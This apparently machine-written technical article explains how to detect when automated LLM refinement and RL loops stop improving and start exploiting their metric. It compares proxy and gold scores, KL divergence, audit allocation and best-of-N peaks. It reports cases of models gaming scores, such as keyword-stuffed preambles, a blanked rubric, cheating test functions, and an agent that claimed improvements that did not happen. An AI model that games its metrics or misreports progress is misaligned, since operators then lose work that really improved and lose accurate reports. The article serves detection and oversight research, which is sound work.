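# Detecting when an automated refinement loop stops improving its output and starts exploiting its metric

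## How refinement loops work and how their scores come to mislead

In an automated refinement loop, a language model produces an output, an evaluator scores it, and the score determines what happens next: a revision, a choice among candidates, or another round of training. The loop may repeat a few times or many thousands of times. Engineers use such loops to polish text, tune the instructions given to other models, search for faster programs, and train language models. These uses all assume that the score reflects something the operator wants, such as a well-argued essay or a correct program. That assumption often holds at first but weakens as the loop continues, and past some point the score may keep rising while the output's quality stalls or falls. This is metric exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking.

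### The parts of a loop

A loop has a generator, an evaluator, a step that acts on the score, and a stopping rule. The generator is nearly always a language model. The evaluator may be a second language model with a grading rubric (a "judge"), ordinary code that runs a program and measures the result, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Loops differ most in how they act on the score.

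Some refinement loops revise in context. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one language model writes a draft, comments on it under a second prompt, and rewrites it under a third. The loop feeds the draft and comments back into the model's input but doesn't change the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training.

Other loops search over many candidates. The simplest method is best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. More elaborate systems keep a population of candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs from a stored pool and a fixed piece of code runs and scores each new program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) says such searches run for hundreds to thousands of cycles. A smaller version became popular in 2026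 as the "Karpathy Loop", named after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As Fortune (2026) described it, an agent gets one file it may edit, one testable metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

The remaining kind retrains the generator on its scores, usually through reinforcement learning. The generator answers a batch of prompts, the evaluator scores the answers, and a weight update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

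The choice of method affects how far a mistake spreads. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading change inside one revision loop may spoil a single answer, while the same change in a shared prompt affects every later answer that uses it. Many practical systems also chain the methods together, using an optimized prompt to produce several responses, a judge to pick one, and the selected responses as training data.

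Stopping rules tend to be crude. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples for revision loops, which are stopping after a preset number of rounds and stopping when output quality appears to have converged. A preset number doesn't depend on quality, and an operator who has only the loop's own score must use that score to judge convergence.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

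Suppose a model revises a student's essay for six rounds. After each round, a judge model rates the essay out of 10, and the next revision follows the judge's comments. Three experienced teachers also rate every version, but neither model sees their ratings. The numbers here are invented, but Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran this task with real essays and human raters in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*.

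| Round | Judge's rating (proxy) | Teachers' mean rating (gold) | Main change in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | Grammar fixes |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.3 | A clearer opening argument |
| 3 | 7.3 | 6.8 | Two concrete examples |
| 4 | 7.9 | 6.8 | Grander vocabulary |
| 5 | 8.4 | 6.5 | A moral at the end of each paragraph |
| 6 | 8.8 | 6.1 | More of both, at greater length |

The loop optimizes the judge's rating, which is called the proxy score. It does not optimize the teachers' rating, called the gold score, which is a more trusted measure of the same quality. Someone who watched only the judge's column would see six good rounds and keep the sixth essay, which the teachers rate below the second. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats a rising proxy score as a hypothesis about quality.

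Onset is the round or training step at which exploitation begins. In the table, onset is round 4 if exploitation means that the proxy rises while the gold score does not, and round 5 if the gold score must fall. Wahi uses the stricter condition as a working sign of over-optimization but does not treat it as covering every case, since an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy while quality stays level. A rollback is a return to an earlier output, checkpoint or population, and here it would restore the essay from round 3.

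A "gold" score is more trusted than the others but still imperfect. Teachers disagree and get tired, and their time costs money. Because human ratings are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. The large model's score served as the gold score, which made it affordable to measure throughout a run, but it doesn't capture any mismatch between that model and what people want.

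### What a rising score can mean

Outside an experiment the operator usually has only the proxy column. A decomposition from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, helps in reading it. They write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the judge systematically overrates, and noise is random error. When the output is really improving, the quality term grows, as in rounds 1 to 3 of the essay.

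In a plateau, the quality term has stopped growing. The loop's records may still look like progress, particularly if they consist of the agent's own reports. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent make repeated changes and measured their effect on a simulated population of users that the agent could not access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 percent of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A flat proxy is also an unreliable sign of a plateau, because quality can already be falling before the proxy levels off.

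Chance fluctuation is harder to recognise, because selection turns noise into an apparent trend. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which open-weight Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. Each round, the loop generates four rewrites, scores them on a fixed set of test questions, and replaces the current instruction with the highest-scoring rewrite if it scores higher. The variances they report imply that, with 16 questions, the measured difference between a rewrite and the current instruction has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points. If all four rewrites are exactly as good as the current instruction, the largest of four independent normal errors still averages about one standard error above zero, so the highest-scoring rewrite will seem several points better and the loop will keep it.

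In real runs, the final score overstated accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy finished 0.6 points below its starting value, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. This outcome meets the literal definition of metric exploitation, since the proxy rose and the gold score did not. However, these loops marked answers by a fixed rule, with no judge whose biases they could exploit, and the error came from chance. Using more questions reduces that kind of error, but it would not correct a judge's tendency to overrate ornate prose.

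There is some theory on how much harm noise can do by itself. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. An output that beats the average on the proxy should then beat it on the gold score by a fraction of that margin:

fraction = variance of gold ÷ (variance of gold + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half the apparent advantage is real. The fraction is never negative, so under these assumptions a higher proxy always means a higher expected gold score, and a gold score that falls as the proxy rises needs another explanation. Hu and Tang show that repeated rounds can lower quality step by step while every accepted change registers as a gain. This happens when nearly every proposed change is slightly harmful, the proposals barely differ, and a keep-if-better rule uses fresh test questions each round. Their exploratory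 runs showed a loss on the banking task, but the pre-registered study did not reproduce it, so the downward drift has stronger mathematical than empirical support.

In metric exploitation proper, the score rises because the bias term grows. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case from a production loop that tuned the instructions of a document-review agent. The judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer, another language model, changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of those words. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, which on its own was indistinguishable from a real improvement, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

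### Exploitation without retraining or intent

Selection alone can cause this, without any change to the model's weights. Wahi works through a made-up generator with five possible outputs. One has the highest proxy score but almost no real quality, and it appears in only 0.5 percent of samples. If a loop draws 100 samples and keeps the highest scorer, it selects this output about 39 percent of the time. With 1,000 samples, it does so about 99 percent of the time.

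In a revision loop, the model's input includes its earlier outputs and the feedback they received, so each new attempt can build on whatever scored well. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues drew attention to the side effects. In their example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter retrieves its previous tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They identify two ways such effects can arise, by refining the outputs or by refining the policy, meaning how the agent goes about its task. Tests on a fixed dataset miss both because the harm arises only after outputs have fed back into later inputs.

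The Twitter case differs from the essay table because engagement really does rise, and the damage appears in a second quality, toxicity, that nobody was scoring. Pan, He and colleagues make this distinction and reserve "reward hacking" for cases where a score diverges from the quality it stands for. The tweets therefore count as metric exploitation if the gold score penalizes toxicity, but not if it counts only engagement. An operator has to choose the gold score before anyone can judge whether a detector is right. The problem has persisted since the models of 2024, and *COBALT* (2026) found a considerable number of cases in recent models that revised code in response to faulty tests.

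The model also doesn't need to understand the flaw or intend to use it. In an early prototype that Wahi describes, a loop was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. One proposed rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding code silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for each one. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the placeholder because its rule was to keep whatever scored best.

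### KL divergence

Much of the research on over-optimization measures how far a loop has moved the generator from its starting point, usually with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. For each output sampled from the changed model, researchers divide its probability under the changed model by its probability under the original. KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the changed model regularly produces outputs the original would almost never have produced.

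KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 nats for 4 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Retraining can move a model much further, and engineers often limit this movement by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence.

KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, but not in which direction. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a proxy that overrates the second. Raising the first output's probability to 70 percent produces a divergence of 0.28 nats and makes the overrated output rarer. Raising the overrated output's probability from 33 to 40 percent, by taking probability from the third, produces a divergence of only 0.013 nats but exploits the proxy.

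### The errors a detector can make

A detector is any procedure that monitors a loop and signals that exploitation has begun. It can fail in two ways. A false stop halts or rolls back a loop that was still improving the gold score. Stopping the essay loop after round 2, for example, would forgo half a point. A missed stop lets the loop keep running after exploitation has begun. If the essay loop runs to round 6, its gold score ends 0.7 points below its peak.

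Two rates summarize these errors over many cases. Recall (the true-positive rate) is the share of exploiting cases in which the detector raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of clean cases in which it raises one. A case may be a whole run, a single round or a single output, and rates measured for one do not apply to the others. The share of alarms that are wrong also depends on how common exploitation is. Suppose 10 loops in 100 exploit their metric and a detector has 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. It will flag 9 exploiting loops and 9 clean ones, so half its alarms are wrong.

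Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen exploiting case receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The area does not depend on any particular threshold, so even a detector with a high value needs a well-chosen threshold to decide when to stop a loop.

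For a running loop, it also matters how soon a detector notices exploitation, and measuring that requires knowing when the exploitation began. Wang and colleagues created a known onset by deliberately biasing the score used in training. They added a bonus to the judge's ordinary score whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They placed the onset at the first training step where two smoothed signals both passed their thresholds: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that showed the feature. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds, then took the most frequent onset as the reference and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval.

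Some intervals were narrow, such as steps 91 to 95 in one run. In another run, where the bonus rewarded a particular format, the reference onset was step 301 and the interval ran to step 443. An alarm at step 380 would be 79 steps after the reference onset, but its distance would count as zero because it falls inside the interval. If a detector never raises an alarm during a run, there is no distance to measure, so Wang and colleagues count those misses separately.

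## Comparing the optimized score with a trusted one

The most direct way to detect metric exploitation is to measure the gold score at intervals while the loop runs and compare it with the proxy score. The main difficulties are getting enough gold measurements and choosing how to compare the two curves, because different methods of comparison trigger an alarm at different times.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

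Gao and colleagues measured both curves in controlled experiments in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score during optimization.

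With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The formulas that fitted these curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, and set the gold score to zero at the start:

best-of-N: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β governs how strongly it bends down. Researchers fit both constants to a particular setup. The proxy score was harder to model, but at larger distances it grew roughly in proportion to d, so it did not reveal the gold score's peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

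Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, since normally distributed noise would only slow the gold score's rise. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

### Where the peak lies

The peak is where the slope of the gold score reaches zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, which gives:

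peak at d = α ÷ 2β, with a gold score of α² ÷ 4β

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives:

peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats of KL divergence. Solving log N − (N − 1)/N = 4 gives about 147 samples. The table shows the same curve at other values of N.

| Samples (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
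|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 2.23 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, with the gold score within about 2 percent of its maximum anywhere between 50 and 400 samples. An operator with noisy measurements will therefore struggle to locate the peak exactly, but missing it slightly will lower the gold score far less than running well past it.

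With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e³, about 20, which is a KL divergence of roughly 400 nats. The fitted constants differ between methods, so this doesn't predict where a real run would peak. But it agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. A KL limit that suits one kind of loop may therefore be useless for another.

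Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Its effect on quality was like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it gives no reason to use the penalty instead of measuring the gold score.

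### How the 2026 revision changes the limit

The constants α and β depend on how many comparisons went into training the proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for that dependence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence in nats, the largest achievable gain in the gold score grows roughly as:

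√(the smaller of log M and K)

A simplified model treats the qualities of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m). A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M outputs and gives no information about any others, so even perfect use of the data can gain at most about σ√(2 log(2M)), by picking the best of those outputs. Separately, a model kept within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

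While K is below log M, the achievable gain grows with d = √K, which matches the initial rise in the earlier curves. Once K exceeds log M, moving the model further does not increase the achievable gain, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. The KL allowance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8 and raises the ceiling on the gain by a factor of only 1.4.

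To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the square root of log M closely, with R² (the share of variation a formula accounts for) between 0.97 and 0.99. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, R² was around 0.95. For their smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. The tests covered best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not include actual policy training or human raters.

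The revision gives an upper bound on the gain but does not predict how far the gold score falls when a loop goes past its limit. It also still requires gold measurements, because σ, α and β all have to be measured on the loop in question.

### Two recent training runs

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded both curves while training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on medical questions. GPT-4o mini, a cheap judge model, scored each answer against a written list of criteria, and the training optimized that score. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to 1,000 separate benchmark questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model from a different developer and costs at least 20 times as much per token.

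Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. The proxy score then kept rising to 72 percent while the gold score declined, averaging 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In a second run, on science questions, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap, because a lenient judge scores every answer higher, good or bad. Constant leniency shifts the whole curve upward but can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. The gold judge could have grown harsher as the model's style changed, but two observations count against this. When the proxy judge erred, it almost always scored too high, and many late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which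 satisfied criteria about structure without adding much content.

The remedy they tested leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. On the medical task, it slowed the later decline but hardly changed the peak, which was 31.2 percent without it and 30.9 and 31.5 percent in the two runs with it. Stopping the ordinary run near step 240 would have given a model with about the same gold-judge score as the best model from either modified run.

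The other run, described in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), used a far cruder proxy. It trained the same Qwen3-8B model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. The smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0 percent (chance level) to 7.2 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers, as the share of responses with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" line dropped from 90 to 11 percent. Responses had grown to fill the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), which left no room for the last line. Accuracy might have fallen less with a longer limit, and the experiment used only one random seed.

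The legal run also shows that a gold score can change little while accuracy collapses. During training, Sahoo and Shenk gave each response +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses at random and a model that never answers both average about zero. Their reported rates imply that the held-out average fell from 0.10 to about 0.035, while accuracy dropped 43 points. Scoring a missing answer as a failure would have made the decline obvious.

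KL divergence would have given little warning either. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 33 percent at step 45. The divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, hundreds of times smaller than at the peaks in the best-of-N example above. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 5 points, but the fall was large and continued.

### Choosing a signal

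An operator who has both scores can compute several warning signals. The table shows three of them for the invented essay ratings from the previous section, where the teachers' mean rating peaked at 6.8 in rounds 3 and 4.

| Round | Gap (proxy − gold) | Change in gold score | Correlation over the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.7 | – |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.00 |
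| 4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.9 | −0.3 | −0.84 |
| 6 | 2.7 | −0.4 | −0.99 |

The gap widens in every round, including the two in which the essay improved. This is normal because noise alone makes the proxy rise faster than the gold score. A rule that stops the loop whenever the gap grows would end this one at round 2, and a fixed threshold works only if someone knows how lenient the judge is. The gap is also meaningful only if both scores use the same scale.

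Sahoo and Shenk try to correct for scale with what they call the Regret Gap:

(rise in proxy since the start) − a × (rise in gold since the start)

The method estimates the constant a from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two scores move together during that period. The gap then stays near zero in a healthy run and grows when the proxy rises without a matching rise in the gold score. In the legal run, the gap ended at about 1.1, but held-out accuracy was already falling during the first tenth of training, so the calibration period contained the problem. The method needs an initial period that the operator has reason to believe is healthy.

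The slope of the gold score is the better guide to when to stop because it directly measures whether the loop is still improving. It doesn't require the gold score and the proxy to share a scale, or any assumption about the proxy. But it is noisy, particularly near the peak, where the true slope is close to zero and it may take several measurements to tell a plateau from a decline. Any flaw in the gold score also affects its slope, as the legal run shows.

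The correlation between the two scores can be computed in two ways. The essay table correlates average scores across rounds, so the value swings from near 1 to near −1 as the two trends diverge. It lags behind the slope because each window includes earlier rounds. The legal run instead correlates the scores of individual responses within a moving window of 128, which tests whether the responses that currently score higher on the proxy are also better. This correlation stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.020. With 128 responses the standard error is about 0.09, so the final value indicates no relationship rather than a negative one. Because the correlation was low from the start, it showed that the proxy was bad but not when exploitation began. A near-zero value can also be harmless if all the responses in a window are about equally good.

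All of these signals reduce the scores to averages or to a single relationship. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares whole distributions of scores. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers periodically collect new human preferences and retrain the reward model. The researchers ran four such rounds, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. Every 300 training steps, they scored answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model.

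They rescaled each reward function to have mean 0 and variance 1 and then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity among proxy scores + average similarity among gold scores − 2 × average similarity between proxy and gold scores

The similarity of two scores is 1 if they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The MMD is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose half the gold scores are −1 and half are +1, while 90 percent of the proxy scores are −1/3 and 10 percent are 3. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so comparing means and variances would not distinguish them. If similarity is e^(−(difference)²/2), the squared MMD is about 0.28. The proxy gives a small group of outputs extremely high scores, and further optimization will favor those outputs.

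In the experiments, the MMD fell and then rose at high KL divergence in all four rounds, and the rise was fastest in the first round. The mean proxy and gold scores drew closer from round to round, and comparing them did not reveal the remaining mismatch. Wolf and colleagues used the MMD to describe training and did not test it as a stopping signal, so its rate of false stops is unknown.

The MMD also compares the two sets of scores without matching them output by output, so it can miss differences in how the models rank the outputs. For example, if the gold model scores three answers −1, 0 and 1 and the proxy scores the same answers 1, 0 and −1, the proxy reverses the order, but the distributions are identical and the MMD is zero. The MMD is therefore useful only in addition to the slope of the gold score.

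In the same experiments, models that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, even with a better proxy, which is a reason to catch the problem early. Gao and colleagues had calculated that replacing the proxy at k equal stages would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed constant. In practice, the benefits shrank after three rounds and depended on where each round started. Restarting from the original model every time was the most reliable choice.

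### Why the training record is not enough

All these signals require a gold score, which is more expensive to obtain than an analysis of the loop's own record. But Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, the record alone isn't enough to detect exploitation, however closely it is analyzed.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. The proof assumes that the check accepts every correct answer but may also accept some wrong ones. It also assumes that the observer can see every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, as well as the model's parameters at each step.

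Two training runs could have the same prompts, starting model, automatic check and random choices, but all the accepted answers are correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Because the check can't detect the wrong answers, it returns the same verdicts in both runs. Training depends only on those verdicts, so every update and every later answer is the same, and the two records are identical. Any alarm that relies on the record alone must therefore sound equally often in both runs, so its recall equals its false-alarm rate. This is no better than guessing, and more detailed logging doesn't help.

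The same argument applies to picking out individual errors. It also rules out any correction that uses only the record and guarantees fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. A correction that helps in one situation would do harm in another where the correct and wrong answers were swapped.

The result applies only to observers who know nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts. Someone who reads a program and sees that it replaces its own tests knows more, and can rule out that the program is a proper solution. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can fail when an observer has such knowledge of the task. Detectors that read logs may therefore work, but they depend on what their designers already know about the task and its likely exploits. Even in their biased-judge experiments, Wang and colleagues could date the onset only because they knew which bias they had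 added.

The paper also explains how the acceptance rate can rise while correctness falls. If p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50 to 80 percent while q rises from 20 to 60 percent, that share falls from 40 to 32 percent. Wrong answers can also reinforce themselves, because each update strengthens them more as their share of accepted answers grows.

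An extreme example is a small language model trained to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The automatic check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of training, 99.4 percent of the model's test answers passed the check, but only 2.2 percent were correct overall.

Moya and colleagues then added audits, which check whether an accepted answer is really correct, and used the results to push the model away from the errors they found. Correctness rose to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter. They built this task to make exploitation easy, so the figures don't transfer to other loops, but they show that outside information can be effective even when it covers a fraction of the outputs.

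### Deciding which outputs to audit

The number of audits a loop needs depends on their purpose. Finding out whether errors exist can take few audits. If a share x of accepted outputs is wrong, n random audits find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n. Sixty audits are enough for a 95 percent chance when 5 percent of outputs are wrong, and about 300 when 1 percent are. Tracking whether the share is rising takes more audits, and suppressing the exploitation depends heavily on which outputs the operator audits.

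*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this last point on programming problems. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a weak check determined the reward for each solution. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the weak check would run. A strong check, the problem's real test suite, could expose the cheating, but the budget allowed it for only about a third of the solutions that passed the weak check. Each run lasted 40 training steps and began from a model that already cheated in 24 percent of its solutions.

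The researchers compared different ways to allocate this budget, with the same penalty for a detected cheat in each. The results below are for the last ten steps, across three random seeds.

| Which solutions to audit | Share of solutions that cheat |
|---|---|
| Whole groups, fewest weak passes first | near zero |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Individual solutions at random | 46–56% |
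| None | 53% |

The difference arises because this training method bases updates on each solution's reward minus the average for its group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group with k passing solutions, the push toward each one is √(15(16 − k)/(16k)). A cheat that is the only solution to pass gets a push of 3.75, while one among twelve passing solutions gets 0.56. An audit therefore prevents the most damage in a group with few passes. Such groups also contained more cheats. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of audits under the successful rule exposed one, compared with 44 to 46 percent when the group order was random.

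The successful rule used about half as many audits as either random method because each step's audit budget was a fixed fraction of the solutions that passed the weak check, and fewer passed once the cheating stopped.

The size of the penalty also mattered. A passing solution earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. The successful runs gave a detected cheat −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass was above it. Scoring detected cheats as ordinary failures was too weak, because when every passing solution in a group was a cheat, all the rewards became equal, and training no longer encouraged cheating but didn't discourage it either. In single runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, cheating ended at 46 percent with the weaker penalty and 0.04 percent with the stronger one.

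Auditing a fifth of the passing solutions was enough to curb cheating, but when only a tenth were audited, the cheating rates at the end of two runs were 40 and 45 percent. Cheating also fell to a few percent or less when Li and colleagues audited random groups and scaled up each correction to make up for the groups they had skipped. But in a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, models trained this way scored 8 to 11.5 points lower on held-out problems than those trained with the fewest-passes rule. The evidence comes from two environments with small models and a strong check that the researchers treated as reliable. If that check had flaws, training could push the model to exploit them.

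The audits that are most useful for correcting a loop overstate how often it cheats, because they concentrate on groups with few passes, which contain an unusually high share of cheats. An operator who also wants to know when to stop the loop needs a separate random sample, or must weight each audit according to how likely the rule was to select it.

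## When drawing more samples lowers quality

For best-of-N, the only stopping question is how many samples to draw. Drawing more raises the chance of getting a good output, but also of getting a bad one that the scorer overrates. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a trained verifier picked better answers as the number of samples per problem grew to 400, and worse ones after that. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), accuracy under three selection methods instead leveled off at around 100 samples, although the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept growing and passed 95 percent. The best-of-N curves that Gao and colleagues fitted also have a peak, but the fit doesn't explain why only some scorers produce one.

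### The quality of the winning output

Suppose we rank all the outputs a model might produce for a prompt by their proxy scores. An output's position in that ranking, u, runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so an output at u = 0.9 outscores 90 percent of what the model produces. Q(u) is the average true quality of the outputs at position u.

A random sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. A sample at position u wins if the other N − 1 samples all land below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so the winner's position has density N u^(N−1). Averaging Q over this density gives the expected quality of the selected output:

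V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues used this identity to choose N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), and Gui, Shao and colleagues used it to audit reward models in *Whether or Where?* (2026). The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order makes no difference.

As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. The winner comes from the top 1 percent of outputs 15 percent of the time when N = 16 and 47 percent of the time when N = 64. Developers usually grade a reward model by how often it prefers the better of two answers, and that figure depends mostly on outputs far below the top.

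Suppose that quality equals proxy position up to the 98th percentile, and that the top 2 percent are worthless outputs that happen to please the scorer. Then Q(u) = u up to 0.98 and 0 above it, which gives:

V(N) = ∫₀^0.98 N u^N du = N/(N + 1) × 0.98^(N+1)

| Samples (N) | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected quality V(N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.480 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.723 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.744 |
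| 16 | 28% | 0.668 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.498 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.265 |

Quality peaks at N = 7, and from N = 34 onward the loop does worse than one random sample. The flaw is hard to see in an average because it lowers the mean quality of the model's outputs only from 0.500 to 0.480. If only the top 0.2 percent of outputs were worthless, the peak would move to N = 22, so making the flaw one-tenth as large allows only about three times as many samples.

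### What one more sample contributes

An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner. For the selection to move up past position u, the current winner must lie below u, which has probability u^N, and the new sample must lie above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the rises and falls in Q that the selection passes gives the value of the extra sample:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

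The weight u^N (1 − u) is never negative, so an extra sample can lower the expected quality V(N) only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so with 50 samples already drawn, the value of another depends mainly on the slope of Q around the 98th percentile.

Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V therefore has at most one peak, so an operator can stop at the first N where the expected gain is zero or negative without missing a higher peak later.

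V can have more than one turning point even when the measure of true quality is bounded, contrary to a stronger result that Khalaf and colleagues state. Suppose an output is correct only if it lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent. Accuracy then rises to 61 percent at N = 3, falls to 5 percent around N = 45 and climbs back to 63 percent by N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues note that a mixture of prompts can also produce several turning points, for instance when quality peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

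### Which scoring errors produce a peak

Whether drawing more samples lowers quality depends on why some outputs get extremely high scores. If a score is the sum of true quality and an error, a very high score may come from a good output with a moderate error or a bad output with a larger one. Which is more likely depends on the distribution of the errors.

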